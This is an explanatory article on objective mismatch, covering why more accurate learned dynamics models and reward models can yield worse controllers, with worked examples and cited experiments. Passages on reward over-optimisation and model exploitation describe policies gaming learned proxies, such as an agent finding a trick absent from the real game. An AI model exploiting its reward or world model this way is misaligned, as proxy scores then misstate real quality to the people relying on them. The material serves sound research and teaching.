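# When accurate learned models make poor controllers: objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning and in reward models

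## What are learned dynamics models and reward models, and how are they trained and used?

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses that model to choose what to do. A model that predicts more accurately can still lead the program to choose worse actions.

The term "objective mismatch" comes from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The model is trained to predict, but the program as a whole is meant to collect reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys 46 papers that try to fix this. A related worry applies to language models, where the learned part is usually a reward model, a network that scores responses as a substitute for human judgement.

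### States, rewards and values

A standard exercise in reinforcement learning is to balance a pole hinged on top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track. Lambert (2025) sets out the task in full in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is everything the program needs to know about the present moment, which here is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push of fixed force to the left or right. The reward is 1 for every time step in which the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright, and the episode ends as soon as either limit is exceeded. The dynamics determine how one state leads to the next, and here they depend on the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and gravity.

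A policy is the rule by which the program picks its actions. Formally it assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The return is the total reward that follows from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is 100 if the pole never falls and about 9.6 if it falls after ten rewarded steps. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize a policy's expected return in the real environment, and "control performance" here means only that expected return.

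Rewards arrive one step at a time, but a push that looks harmless now may make a fall unavoidable half a second later. Value functions deal with this. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. For a program that always continues in the best way, the two obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

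Here $R$ is the reward function and $M(s'\mid s,a)$ is the dynamics, the probability of landing in state $s'$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Once $Q$ is known, the best action in a state is the one with the highest $Q$. For a fixed policy, which may not be optimal, an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum in the equation. The dynamics enter the equation only through the expected value of the next state, and several remedies for objective mismatch build on that fact.

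### Fitting a dynamics model

A model-free method estimates values or improves the policy directly from experience in the real environment. This works, but it can take many failed attempts. A model-based method also learns an estimate $\hat M$ of the dynamics, so much of the trial and error can happen inside the model, where failures do no damage. In the basic algorithm, as Wei and colleagues describe it, the agent acts in the environment and stores what happened, updates the model on the stored data, uses the model to update the policy, and repeats until time runs out.

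The stored data are transitions: a state, an action, the reward, and the state that followed. The usual way to fit a model to them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the highest probability to what actually happened:

$$\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the stored data. The quantity inside the brackets is the log-likelihood, and it serves as the ordinary measure of how well a dynamics model predicts.

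*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) starts with problems small enough to write down in a table, where maximum likelihood is just counting. Suppose we sort the states of the cart and pole into coarse bins. If the program pushed right ten times from one bin, and seven of those pushes led to the bin "nearly upright", the estimated probability of that outcome is 0.7. If the program tries every action in every bin often enough, the estimates converge on the true probabilities.

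Continuous states need a function that generalises between visits, which nowadays means a neural network. The simplest version outputs a single predicted next state and learns by minimising the squared distance to the observed one. A more informative version outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that both depend on the state and action. Its negative log-likelihood, up to constants, is

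$$(\mu - s')^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu - s') + \log\det \Sigma$$

The first term measures the prediction error relative to the predicted uncertainty, so a large error adds less to the loss where the model predicted a wide spread. The second term penalizes that spread; without it, the network could lower its loss by predicting enormous uncertainty everywhere. Squared error is the special case in which the variance is constant.

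These losses average over the states in the training data, so they depend on the behaviour of whichever policy collected it. They also don't include reward, so an error of a given size in the cart's velocity adds the same amount to the loss whether the pole is safely upright or about to fall.

### Planning and simulated experience

A program can use a fitted model either to plan when it chooses each action or to train a policy beforehand on experience that the model generates.

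Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, took the planning route with an algorithm named PETS. It begins with one trial of random actions and fits five Gaussian networks, each to its own resampled copy of the data; where data are scarce the five tend to disagree, which gives a rough warning that the predictions there are guesswork. Then, at every time step:

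1. The planner samples many candidate sequences of actions, for instance "right, right, left, right" for a pole that leans to the right.
2. The model predicts where each sequence leads, using 20 simulated copies of the current state to represent the uncertainty, and the planner adds up the predicted rewards.
3. The planner shifts its sampling towards the sequences that did best, and tries again.
4. The program executes only the first action of the winning sequence, observes where the cart and pole really are, and plans afresh.

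Planning many steps and executing only the first is called model predictive control. PETS has no separate policy network; the planner and the model together are the policy. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS matched the long-run performance of good model-free methods with 8 times less experience than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The advantage was smaller on the cart and pole, where a Gaussian process, an older kind of model, did slightly better.

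Planning is slow because the whole search runs again at every step. The alternative is to do the computation in advance by training a policy. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm, MBPO, that picks a state from the real data, lets the current policy act for a few steps inside the model from there, and stores the imagined transitions. An ordinary model-free method then uses the imagined data to improve the policy. The algorithm keeps collecting real data, refitting the model and repeating the process. The idea goes back to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna algorithm, which corresponds to imagined runs of a single step. For the cart and pole, the result is a network that maps four numbers to a push almost instantly and was trained mostly on imagined data.

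Whichever method a designer chooses, the program ends up taking the actions that the model rates highest. This is a demanding use of a model, and quite different from predicting a random sample of transitions.

### From preferences to a reward model

With the pole, the reward is a simple rule and the dynamics are unknown. In language model training, the dynamics are known, since the model's answer simply appears as text, but nobody can write down a formula for how good the answer is. For example, the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" might get two answers. Answer A says, in one sentence, that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid. Answer B is a polished paragraph that wrongly claims ice floats because of the air bubbles trapped inside it.

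Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the missing formula with a learned one. Lambert sets out how the pieces of the standard problem change:

| | Cart and pole | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Four physical quantities | The prompt |
| Action | One push | A complete response |
| What follows | A new state | The episode ends |
| Reward | A known rule, applied at every step | A learned score for the whole response |
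| Discount factor | Usually below 1 | Usually 1 |
| Policy at the start | Random | A pretrained language model |

(Conversations over several turns, and agents that use tools, bring back something like a sequence of states. The single-response case is the one on which most of the research on reward models rests.)

The raw material is preference pairs. A person, or nowadays often another language model, reads answers A and B and picks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To connect scores with choices, the standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A depend only on the difference between the scores:

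$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose a human chose answer A over answer B. If the reward model scores A 1.2 and B 0.4, it assigns that choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. With the scores swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

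Both models are trained by maximum likelihood, which maximises the probability of observed transitions for the dynamics model and of observed choices for the reward model. Neither loss refers to the policy that will later depend on the trained model.

### Training a language model against the scores

The language model is now the policy, and training pushes it towards responses that score well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two quantities here. The ground-truth reward is the quality that people care about and that nobody can observe directly. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training actually maximises, in the hope that the ground truth will rise with it. To keep the policy from wandering too far in pursuit of the proxy, the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

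$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses sampled from the new policy. It is large when the new policy often produces text that the reference policy would hardly ever have produced.

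Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective: $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose answers A and B were the only possible responses and were equally likely under the original policy. With the scores above, the best policy gives answer A about 83% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the policy almost certain to choose the higher-scoring answer even when the scores differ modestly, including when the reward model has ranked the answers wrongly.

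The set of possible responses is far too large for this formula, so designers approach the solution step by step with policy-gradient methods. The policy samples some responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its score minus a baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simple method, uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. If the policy samples just A and B, A has an advantage of 0.8 and B has an advantage of −0.8. PPO, the method behind the early RLHF systems, estimates the baseline with a learned value function and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. GRPO, common in more recent work, drops the value function and compares responses within a group.

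RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert describes a longer sequence that also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Many developers switch off the KL penalty for this kind of reinforcement learning.

Best-of-$n$ uses a reward model without training the policy at all. The language model writes $n$ responses to the ice question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. This also shifts the distribution of responses away from the original policy, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the shift directly from $n$:

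$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is about 0.6 for $n = 4$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$. It grows so slowly that best-of-$n$ remains a fairly local search around the original model even for large $n$. Best-of-$n$ works roughly like planning for the cart and pole, since both generate candidates, score them with a learned model, and keep the best one.

### Measuring whether a reward model is any good

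Most benchmarks for reward models report ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues define it, for a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ over pairs of responses, as the probability that the reward model $r$ and the ground truth $r_G$ put a pair in the same order:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal D}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim \mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

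The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect accuracy. If A is the preferred answer, a reward model that scores A and B at 1.2 and 0.4 ranks the pair correctly, and so does one that scores them at 0.41 and 0.40, although the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.37 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Accuracy also depends on $\mathcal D$. Benchmark pairs often come from other language models, whereas during policy training the reward model scores the current policy's outputs.

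Testing whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better language model requires ground-truth scores, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from OpenAI's InstructGPT, as the ground truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held out 10% of the pairs as a test set. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy, with best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as reward over-optimisation.

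Much of the experimental work on reward models borrows this design because it lets researchers consult the ground truth as often as they like. However, the gold model's labels lack the noise found in human labels. The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may well share blind spots. If both overrated confident paragraphs, for example, the gold score would not reveal it.

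## Why can a more accurate model produce a worse controller?

Suppose a program has to choose once between two actions, Left and Right. Left always returns a reward of 0.6. Right returns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice, with an average reward of 0.7. Right also turns on a light 90% of the time, but the light has nothing to do with the reward.

Two learned models agree about Left and differ about Right. Model A has the light right but puts the chance of a win at 0.55. Model B has the win right but treats the light as a coin flip. Their expected log-likelihoods on Right, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are:

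$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad \underbrace{0.7\ln 0.55 + 0.3\ln 0.45}_{\text{win: }-0.658} + \underbrace{0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1}_{\text{light: }-0.325} = -0.983\\
B:&\quad \underbrace{0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3}_{\text{win: }-0.611} + \underbrace{0.9\ln 0.5 + 0.1\ln 0.5}_{\text{light: }-0.693} = -1.304
\end{aligned}$$

A's log-likelihood is about 0.32 nats higher than B's, so A is clearly the better model by the usual measure. But A predicts an expected return of 0.55 for Right, less than the 0.6 from Left, so a program that plans with A chooses Left and loses 0.1 of expected return. A program that plans with B chooses Right. The return depends only on the win, but A's mistake about the win lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.05, while B's mistake about the light lowers B's by 0.37.

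### Order and exact values

A planner takes the action with the highest predicted value, so an error does harm only if it changes which action that is. For example, a third model, C, represents the light correctly but puts the chance of a win at 0.99. Its log-likelihood is −1.71, well below those of the other two models, and it overestimates the value of Right by 0.29. It still picks Right, so the program loses no reward.

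*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) proves a general version. If every predicted value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the chosen action is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. If the true gap between the two best actions is more than $2\varepsilon$, there is no loss. In the example the gap is 0.1, so errors smaller than 0.05 cannot change the choice.

However, the order has to be right at every decision the program faces, so exact values still matter. Suppose that one step earlier the program could have taken a sure 0.8 instead of going on to the choice between Left and Right. Model C's estimate for going on is 0.99, so the program gives up the 0.8 for something actually worth 0.7.

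### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The standard justification for training on likelihood anyway is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Wei and colleagues give a more recent form of it. Let $\pi_b$ be the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that collected the data. Let $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ be an upper limit on the KL divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions that $\pi_b$ visits. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be an upper limit on how far a new policy $\pi$ diverges from $\pi_b$ in any state. If rewards are never larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, then

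$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in the real environment and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ is its expected return inside the model. In words, if the model predicts well on the data, and the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data, then the model's forecast of the new policy's return is about right.

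That guarantee is about evaluating a policy. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how to derive a guarantee about choosing one. If the model misjudges each policy's return by at most $e$, the policy that looks best in the model has a true return at most $2e below that of the best policy. The worst case occurs when the model overrates the chosen policy by $e$ and underrates the best one by $e$.

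The constants are a problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL error of 0.01, the first term is

$$\frac{\sqrt2 \times 0.99}{0.01^2}\times\sqrt{0.01} \approx 1{,}400$$

No return can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound rules nothing out.

Some of this comes from a loose proof. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual argument adds newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They derive the tightest possible bound for a given error in the transition probabilities. With a KL error of 0.01 in every state, even their bound allows the forecast to be off by as much as 87.5.

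It's also easy to construct a case where a small KL error really does this much damage. Picture a machine that pays 1 at every step forever, and a model that gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. The KL error is 0.01, and the model forecasts a return of about 50 when the real return is 100. (If the model makes the same mistake about every available action, though, the order survives and the program loses nothing.)

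The damage is so large because the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. Luo and colleagues point out that errors in the reward are much less serious. If the model gets every reward wrong by 0.01, the forecast is off by at most 1. However, the 2020 paper *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves that the model term grows only linearly if the model is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish predicted transitions from real ones.

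The lemma still justifies maximizing likelihood when the model's error can go to zero. A model's expected log-likelihood equals the best achievable value minus its KL divergence from the truth, so raising the likelihood lowers the divergence. If the class of models contains the true dynamics and there are enough data, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the whole model term, however large the constant. (At a discount of 0.99, the KL error must be below about 0.00005 for the model term to be under 100.) In the Left/Right example, a learner that could set both probabilities freely would end up at 0.7 and 0.9 and choose Right.

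This is usually not possible in large problems. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) distinguishes the "realizable" case, where some model in the class matches the real system, from the "agnostic" case, where there may be no such model and some error can remain however much data arrives. The lemma's second term is also a problem because it is small only if the new policy stays close to the old one, but Wei and colleagues note that the aim is usually to improve on the old policy quickly.

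There are four main ways in which a good fit then leads to bad control, and they often occur together.

### Capacity spent on irrelevant detail

When a model cannot represent everything in its data, maximising likelihood tends to make it fit whatever takes up most of the data. Lee and colleagues construct an extreme case. Each of two actions produces eleven bits, only one of which determines the reward, and the model must describe all eleven bits of an action with a single probability.

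| | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reward bit is 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance that each irrelevant bit is 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability fitted to all eleven bits | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Probability fitted to the reward bit alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The maximum-likelihood fit is the average over the eleven bits. A program that uses it picks the worse action every time and loses 0.5 of expected return. With these numbers, one irrelevant bit would be enough to reverse the order, since the averages would be 0.45 and 0.6.

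The model in this example has unrealistically little capacity, but the example resembles a real task. Some AI agents predict how a machine-learning program would run instead of running it. In the log of such a run, a few tokens give the final score and many more belong to progress messages, so a model fitted to the whole log learns mostly about progress messages. One response is to use a value-aware loss, which measures errors by their effect on predicted values.

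### Distribution shift

A model can also fit its training data well and still fail because the policy reaches states the data don't cover. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a simulated helicopter that has 21 state variables and 4 controls. If the training data come from watching an expert fly a manoeuvre, the model is accurate near the expert's path. But the controller computed from the model flies a little differently and drifts into states the expert never visited, where it relies on untested predictions.

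Their bound on the resulting loss multiplies the training error by a density ratio, which is how many times more often the new policy visits a state and action than the training data did, measured where that number is largest. If the policy goes where there are no data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

In their two hovering tasks, they collected training data in three ways. When they fitted a model only to the data from one of these ways, just one of the three led to a good controller. When they also kept adding data from flights by the learned controllers, all three did. The models were linear throughout, so lack of capacity can't explain the failures.

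### One-step errors that compound

Models are usually trained to predict one step ahead from a real state. Predicting further ahead requires feeding each prediction back in as the input for the next, so every step after the first starts from a predicted state rather than a real one.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives an example from a simple game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point and each hit adds 10, with 10 more for hitting a bullseye that slides back and forth across the target. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

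This flaw makes the model with the lowest possible one-step error useless for planning, even though the program can score well without aiming at bullseyes. The model's first wrong bullseye produces an image unlike any in the training data, the next prediction is worse, and within a few steps the targets tend to vanish. Talvitie also shows a second model that makes the same one-step errors on real images but gives sensible predictions when its input is slightly garbled. That model is good enough to plan with, although its one-step accuracy is no better than the first model's.

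How fast errors grow depends on the system. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and the dynamics stretch differences between states by a factor $L$, the error after $H$ steps can reach roughly $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, that is about 1.9 after 20 steps. If the dynamics instead shrink differences, with $L = 0.8$, the total error never exceeds 0.05.

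Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict simple linear systems whose stability they could adjust. In stable systems, the prediction error quickly levelled off. It grew sharply as the systems approached instability and became too large to plot once they were unstable. Many control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, involve keeping a system near an unstable point, so they are exposed to these large errors.

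Even so, compounding errors don't always ruin control. A controller that replans at every step starts each plan from the real state, which limits how far the errors can build up. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) compares planning with ensembles of learned models against planning with the true dynamics, using the same amount of search. The learned models were accurate enough for the simple tasks tested. On cart-pole, one of the ensembles scored 158.57, against 151.01 with the true dynamics, and on a pendulum it scored −177.45, against −183.67.

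### Model exploitation

A planner searches for plans that the model rates highly, and a plan can be rated highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's errors about them are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest rating will on average be overrated by about 2.5, because when the plans are equally good, choosing the highest rating means choosing the largest error in the plan's favor.

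In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In some early runs, the agent found a trick that does not exist in the real game. Its movements stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting and put out any fireball that began to form.

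They could also adjust how random the imitation was, with a temperature setting. The score is the number of time steps survived, out of at most 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature the agent had a nearly perfect score in the model and did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. A temperature of 1 uses the probabilities as the network learned them. The best real score came at 1.15, which means that making the model noisier than its fit to the data seems to have produced a better controller. (Scores at both settings varied by about 500 either way, so the difference between 868 and 1,092 is less certain than the collapse at low temperatures.)

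How much exploitation occurs depends on the planner as well as the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two planners on the same kind of learned model in a task that requires reaching a goal in a maze. One planner improves its actions by following the model's gradients, and the other searches by sampling, as PETS does. The paper measures how much closer to the goal a plan ended in the model than in the simulator. This gap grew during planning for the gradient planner but was almost absent for the sampling planner. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that small, smooth gradient steps lead more easily to states outside the training data, where the model is unreliable.

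A model's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how well a controller that uses it will perform. *Mismatched No More* observes that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or behave so that it never encounters an inaccurate model's errors.

### The older root in control engineering

Control engineers met this problem decades earlier in system identification, the practice of fitting a model to measurements of a system. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes the traditional approach, in which engineers first excite the system in ways designed to cover all its states and actions, then use the resulting model for any task. This approach assumes practically unlimited data and a model that is good everywhere. Model-based reinforcement learning is meant to work with little data, most of it from the path towards one goal.

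According to Gevers's *Identification for Control* (2005), until the late 1980s engineers usually identified the best model they could and then designed a controller as if that model were the true system. Gevers writes that an exact model is the best one for every purpose, but the quality of an approximate model depends on what it is for.

In an example he takes from Robert Skelton, the true system is $\dot y = u - y$, where $y$ is the output, $\dot y$ its rate of change and $u$ the control input. The model omits the last term, giving $\dot y = u$. Under a constant input of 1, the true output levels off at 1 while the model's output rises forever, so the model's prediction is very poor. But under a strong feedback controller, $u = -100y$, the true system becomes $\dot y = -101y$ and the model becomes $\dot y = -100y$, which are nearly the same.

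A model can also respond almost identically to the real system without a controller, yet be wrong about how the system behaves under feedback. Skelton's *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models*, a late-1980s NASA report, considers such a model, which leaves out a very fast lag in a sensor or motor. With strong enough feedback, the real system can become unstable while the model predicts smooth behaviour. If the real system has two such lags, each a hundred times faster than its main response, it becomes unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 204. Skelton concluded that modelling errors need to be "appropriate" for the controller and need not be small.

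This is circular because the right model depends on the controller, and engineers compute the controller from the model. During the 1990s they handled this by repeating a cycle in which they fit a model, designed a controller, collected new data with that controller running, and fit the model again. Gevers says that industry adopted these schemes quickly, although they don't always converge. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) found in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* that collecting data with a controller running gives the best final controller even when the model class contains the true system. With limited data the model always has some error, and how the data are collected affects where that error falls.

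Reinforcement learning researchers later reached the same view. Talvitie credits Sorg and colleagues (2010) and Joseph and colleagues (2013) with pointing out that the model with the best one-step accuracy is not necessarily the best for planning.

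## How well does predictive accuracy track control performance in experiments?

If likelihood predicts control performance, models of the same system with higher likelihood should achieve higher returns. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* tests this on two simulated tasks, using 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, all trained with PETS.

For each model, the researchers ran the controller ten times and averaged the return. They also computed the model's log-likelihood on three datasets. The expert data come from runs with very high returns (above 179 on the cart and pole, where the maximum is 180, and above 10,000 on the half-cheetah). The on-policy data come from PETS's own successful attempts. The third dataset covers the whole range of states and actions, with an even grid for the cart and pole and random samples for the half-cheetah, which has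 too many dimensions for a grid. The correlations between log-likelihood and return were:

| Data used to measure likelihood | Cart and pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On the cart and pole, the correlation between predictive accuracy and control performance weakens as the data include more states that a good controller never visits. On the half-cheetah, the correlation is instead weakest on the expert data, where the models fall into two clusters. The paper links these clusters to early trials in which the cheetah failed and couldn't recover.

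Some of the weakness in the correlation comes from how the researchers measured likelihood. They first used small random batches of transitions, where a single outlier can dominate the average. When they drew each batch from consecutive steps of one trajectory, the half-cheetah's on-policy correlation rose from just under 0.5 to 0.63. Larger random batches alone raised it to 0.54. On the cart and pole, using consecutive steps raised the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.36.

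The paper argues that the correlation should be perfect if the usual assumptions behind model-based reinforcement learning hold, but that standard is too strict. An average over ten trials is still noisy, and if many cart-pole models are close to the maximum return, differences in their likelihood can't show up as differences in return. The correlation also depends on which models are included, and adding some barely trained ones would raise it.

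The two simulated tasks show that higher likelihood doesn't guarantee better control, even on easy problems, but they can't show how large the mismatch usually is. All the models come from one algorithm, and the paper recommends running the same tests on others, such as MBPO.

### Training past the best controller

Developers usually decide when to stop training a model by its loss on held-out data (the validation loss). *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* trains cart-pole models on the grid data and runs the controller after every epoch (full pass through the data). With the Gaussian networks that PETS uses, the return rose to a high level and later fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving at epoch 500. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore have meant training well past the point where the controller performed best.

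However, the models' error on PETS's own data began to rise before the return fell, so a validation set drawn from states the controller visits would have been a better guide than the grid.

Many newer models predict a compressed representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. Each model's representation has its own scale, so the raw losses of different models aren't comparable. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied a model of this type, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) with 15 million parameters. To make losses comparable, they trained a separate network to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the representation, and measured prediction errors in those quantities.

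They took a published model, trained it for five more epochs with three random seeds, and ran a planner on every checkpoint. On PushT, a task that involves moving a block around a flat workspace, the averages were:

| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% |
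| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% |

Prediction error fell and control success rose in the first epoch. Over the fifteen checkpoints after that, the correlation between them was −0.010. Including the starting model changes the correlation to −0.88, almost entirely because of the first-epoch improvement.

The flat part of this curve is only weak evidence that reducing error stopped improving performance. In the first epoch, a 32% fall in error came with a gain of 4.4 percentage points. At the same rate, the remaining fall would add only about 1.1 points, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't detect effects smaller than 4 to 7 points. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero whether or not the original relationship still held.

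The result on TwoRoom, a navigation task, is more convincing. Five extra epochs of training cut the one-step prediction error by 93%, but planning success changed by −0.7 percentage points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). The original model succeeded 82% to 88% of the time, so there was room for improvement. The study covers only one architecture and one family of checkpoints.

It also shows how noisy these comparisons are. On a third task, moving a cube, the same model scored from 58% to 84% depending on the planner's random seed. A comparison based on one run per model could easily show a large effect where there is none.

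### Control that collapses while the loss improves

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, report a more dramatic failure. They trained recurrent world models, similar to those in the Dreamer agents, on 872 human-played episodes of LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. They saved a checkpoint every five epochs and used each one to plan in 20 episodes.

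In one run, the smoothed return peaked at +153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving. Five of eight runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but did well on another. Among five runs compared, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return, +189.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for another quantity that would predict a collapse without running the controller. They computed 108 summaries of the models' behaviour on logged data across 17 training runs. None predicted the outcome better than the best of 108 candidates would be expected to by chance. The most promising summary had an absolute correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but on 12 new runs its correlations with the two outcome measures were only −0.17 and −0.09.

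In earlier versions of the paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed success with a measure called the reward observability fraction, which is roughly the share of the reward prediction's sensitivity that depends on things the next observations can reveal. They based the claim on a single training run, in which the measure had a correlation of −0.71 with the return. In further runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

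The world models were still useful. A policy trained inside a good checkpoint averaged +189.5 on new episodes, against +183.7 for a model-free policy that had used about 65 times as much experience. But finding the good checkpoint required testing the planner in the real game. The task also matters, since none of eight runs collapsed on Reacher, a simulated arm task whose reward can be predicted almost entirely from the current observation and action.

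In LunarLander, much of the return depends on rare events at the end of an episode. A crash subtracts 100 points, but starting 25 steps before a logged crash, the models predicted a penalty of only 7 to 10 points. They made the same error in runs that didn't collapse, so it can't explain by itself why others did.

### Small errors in important places

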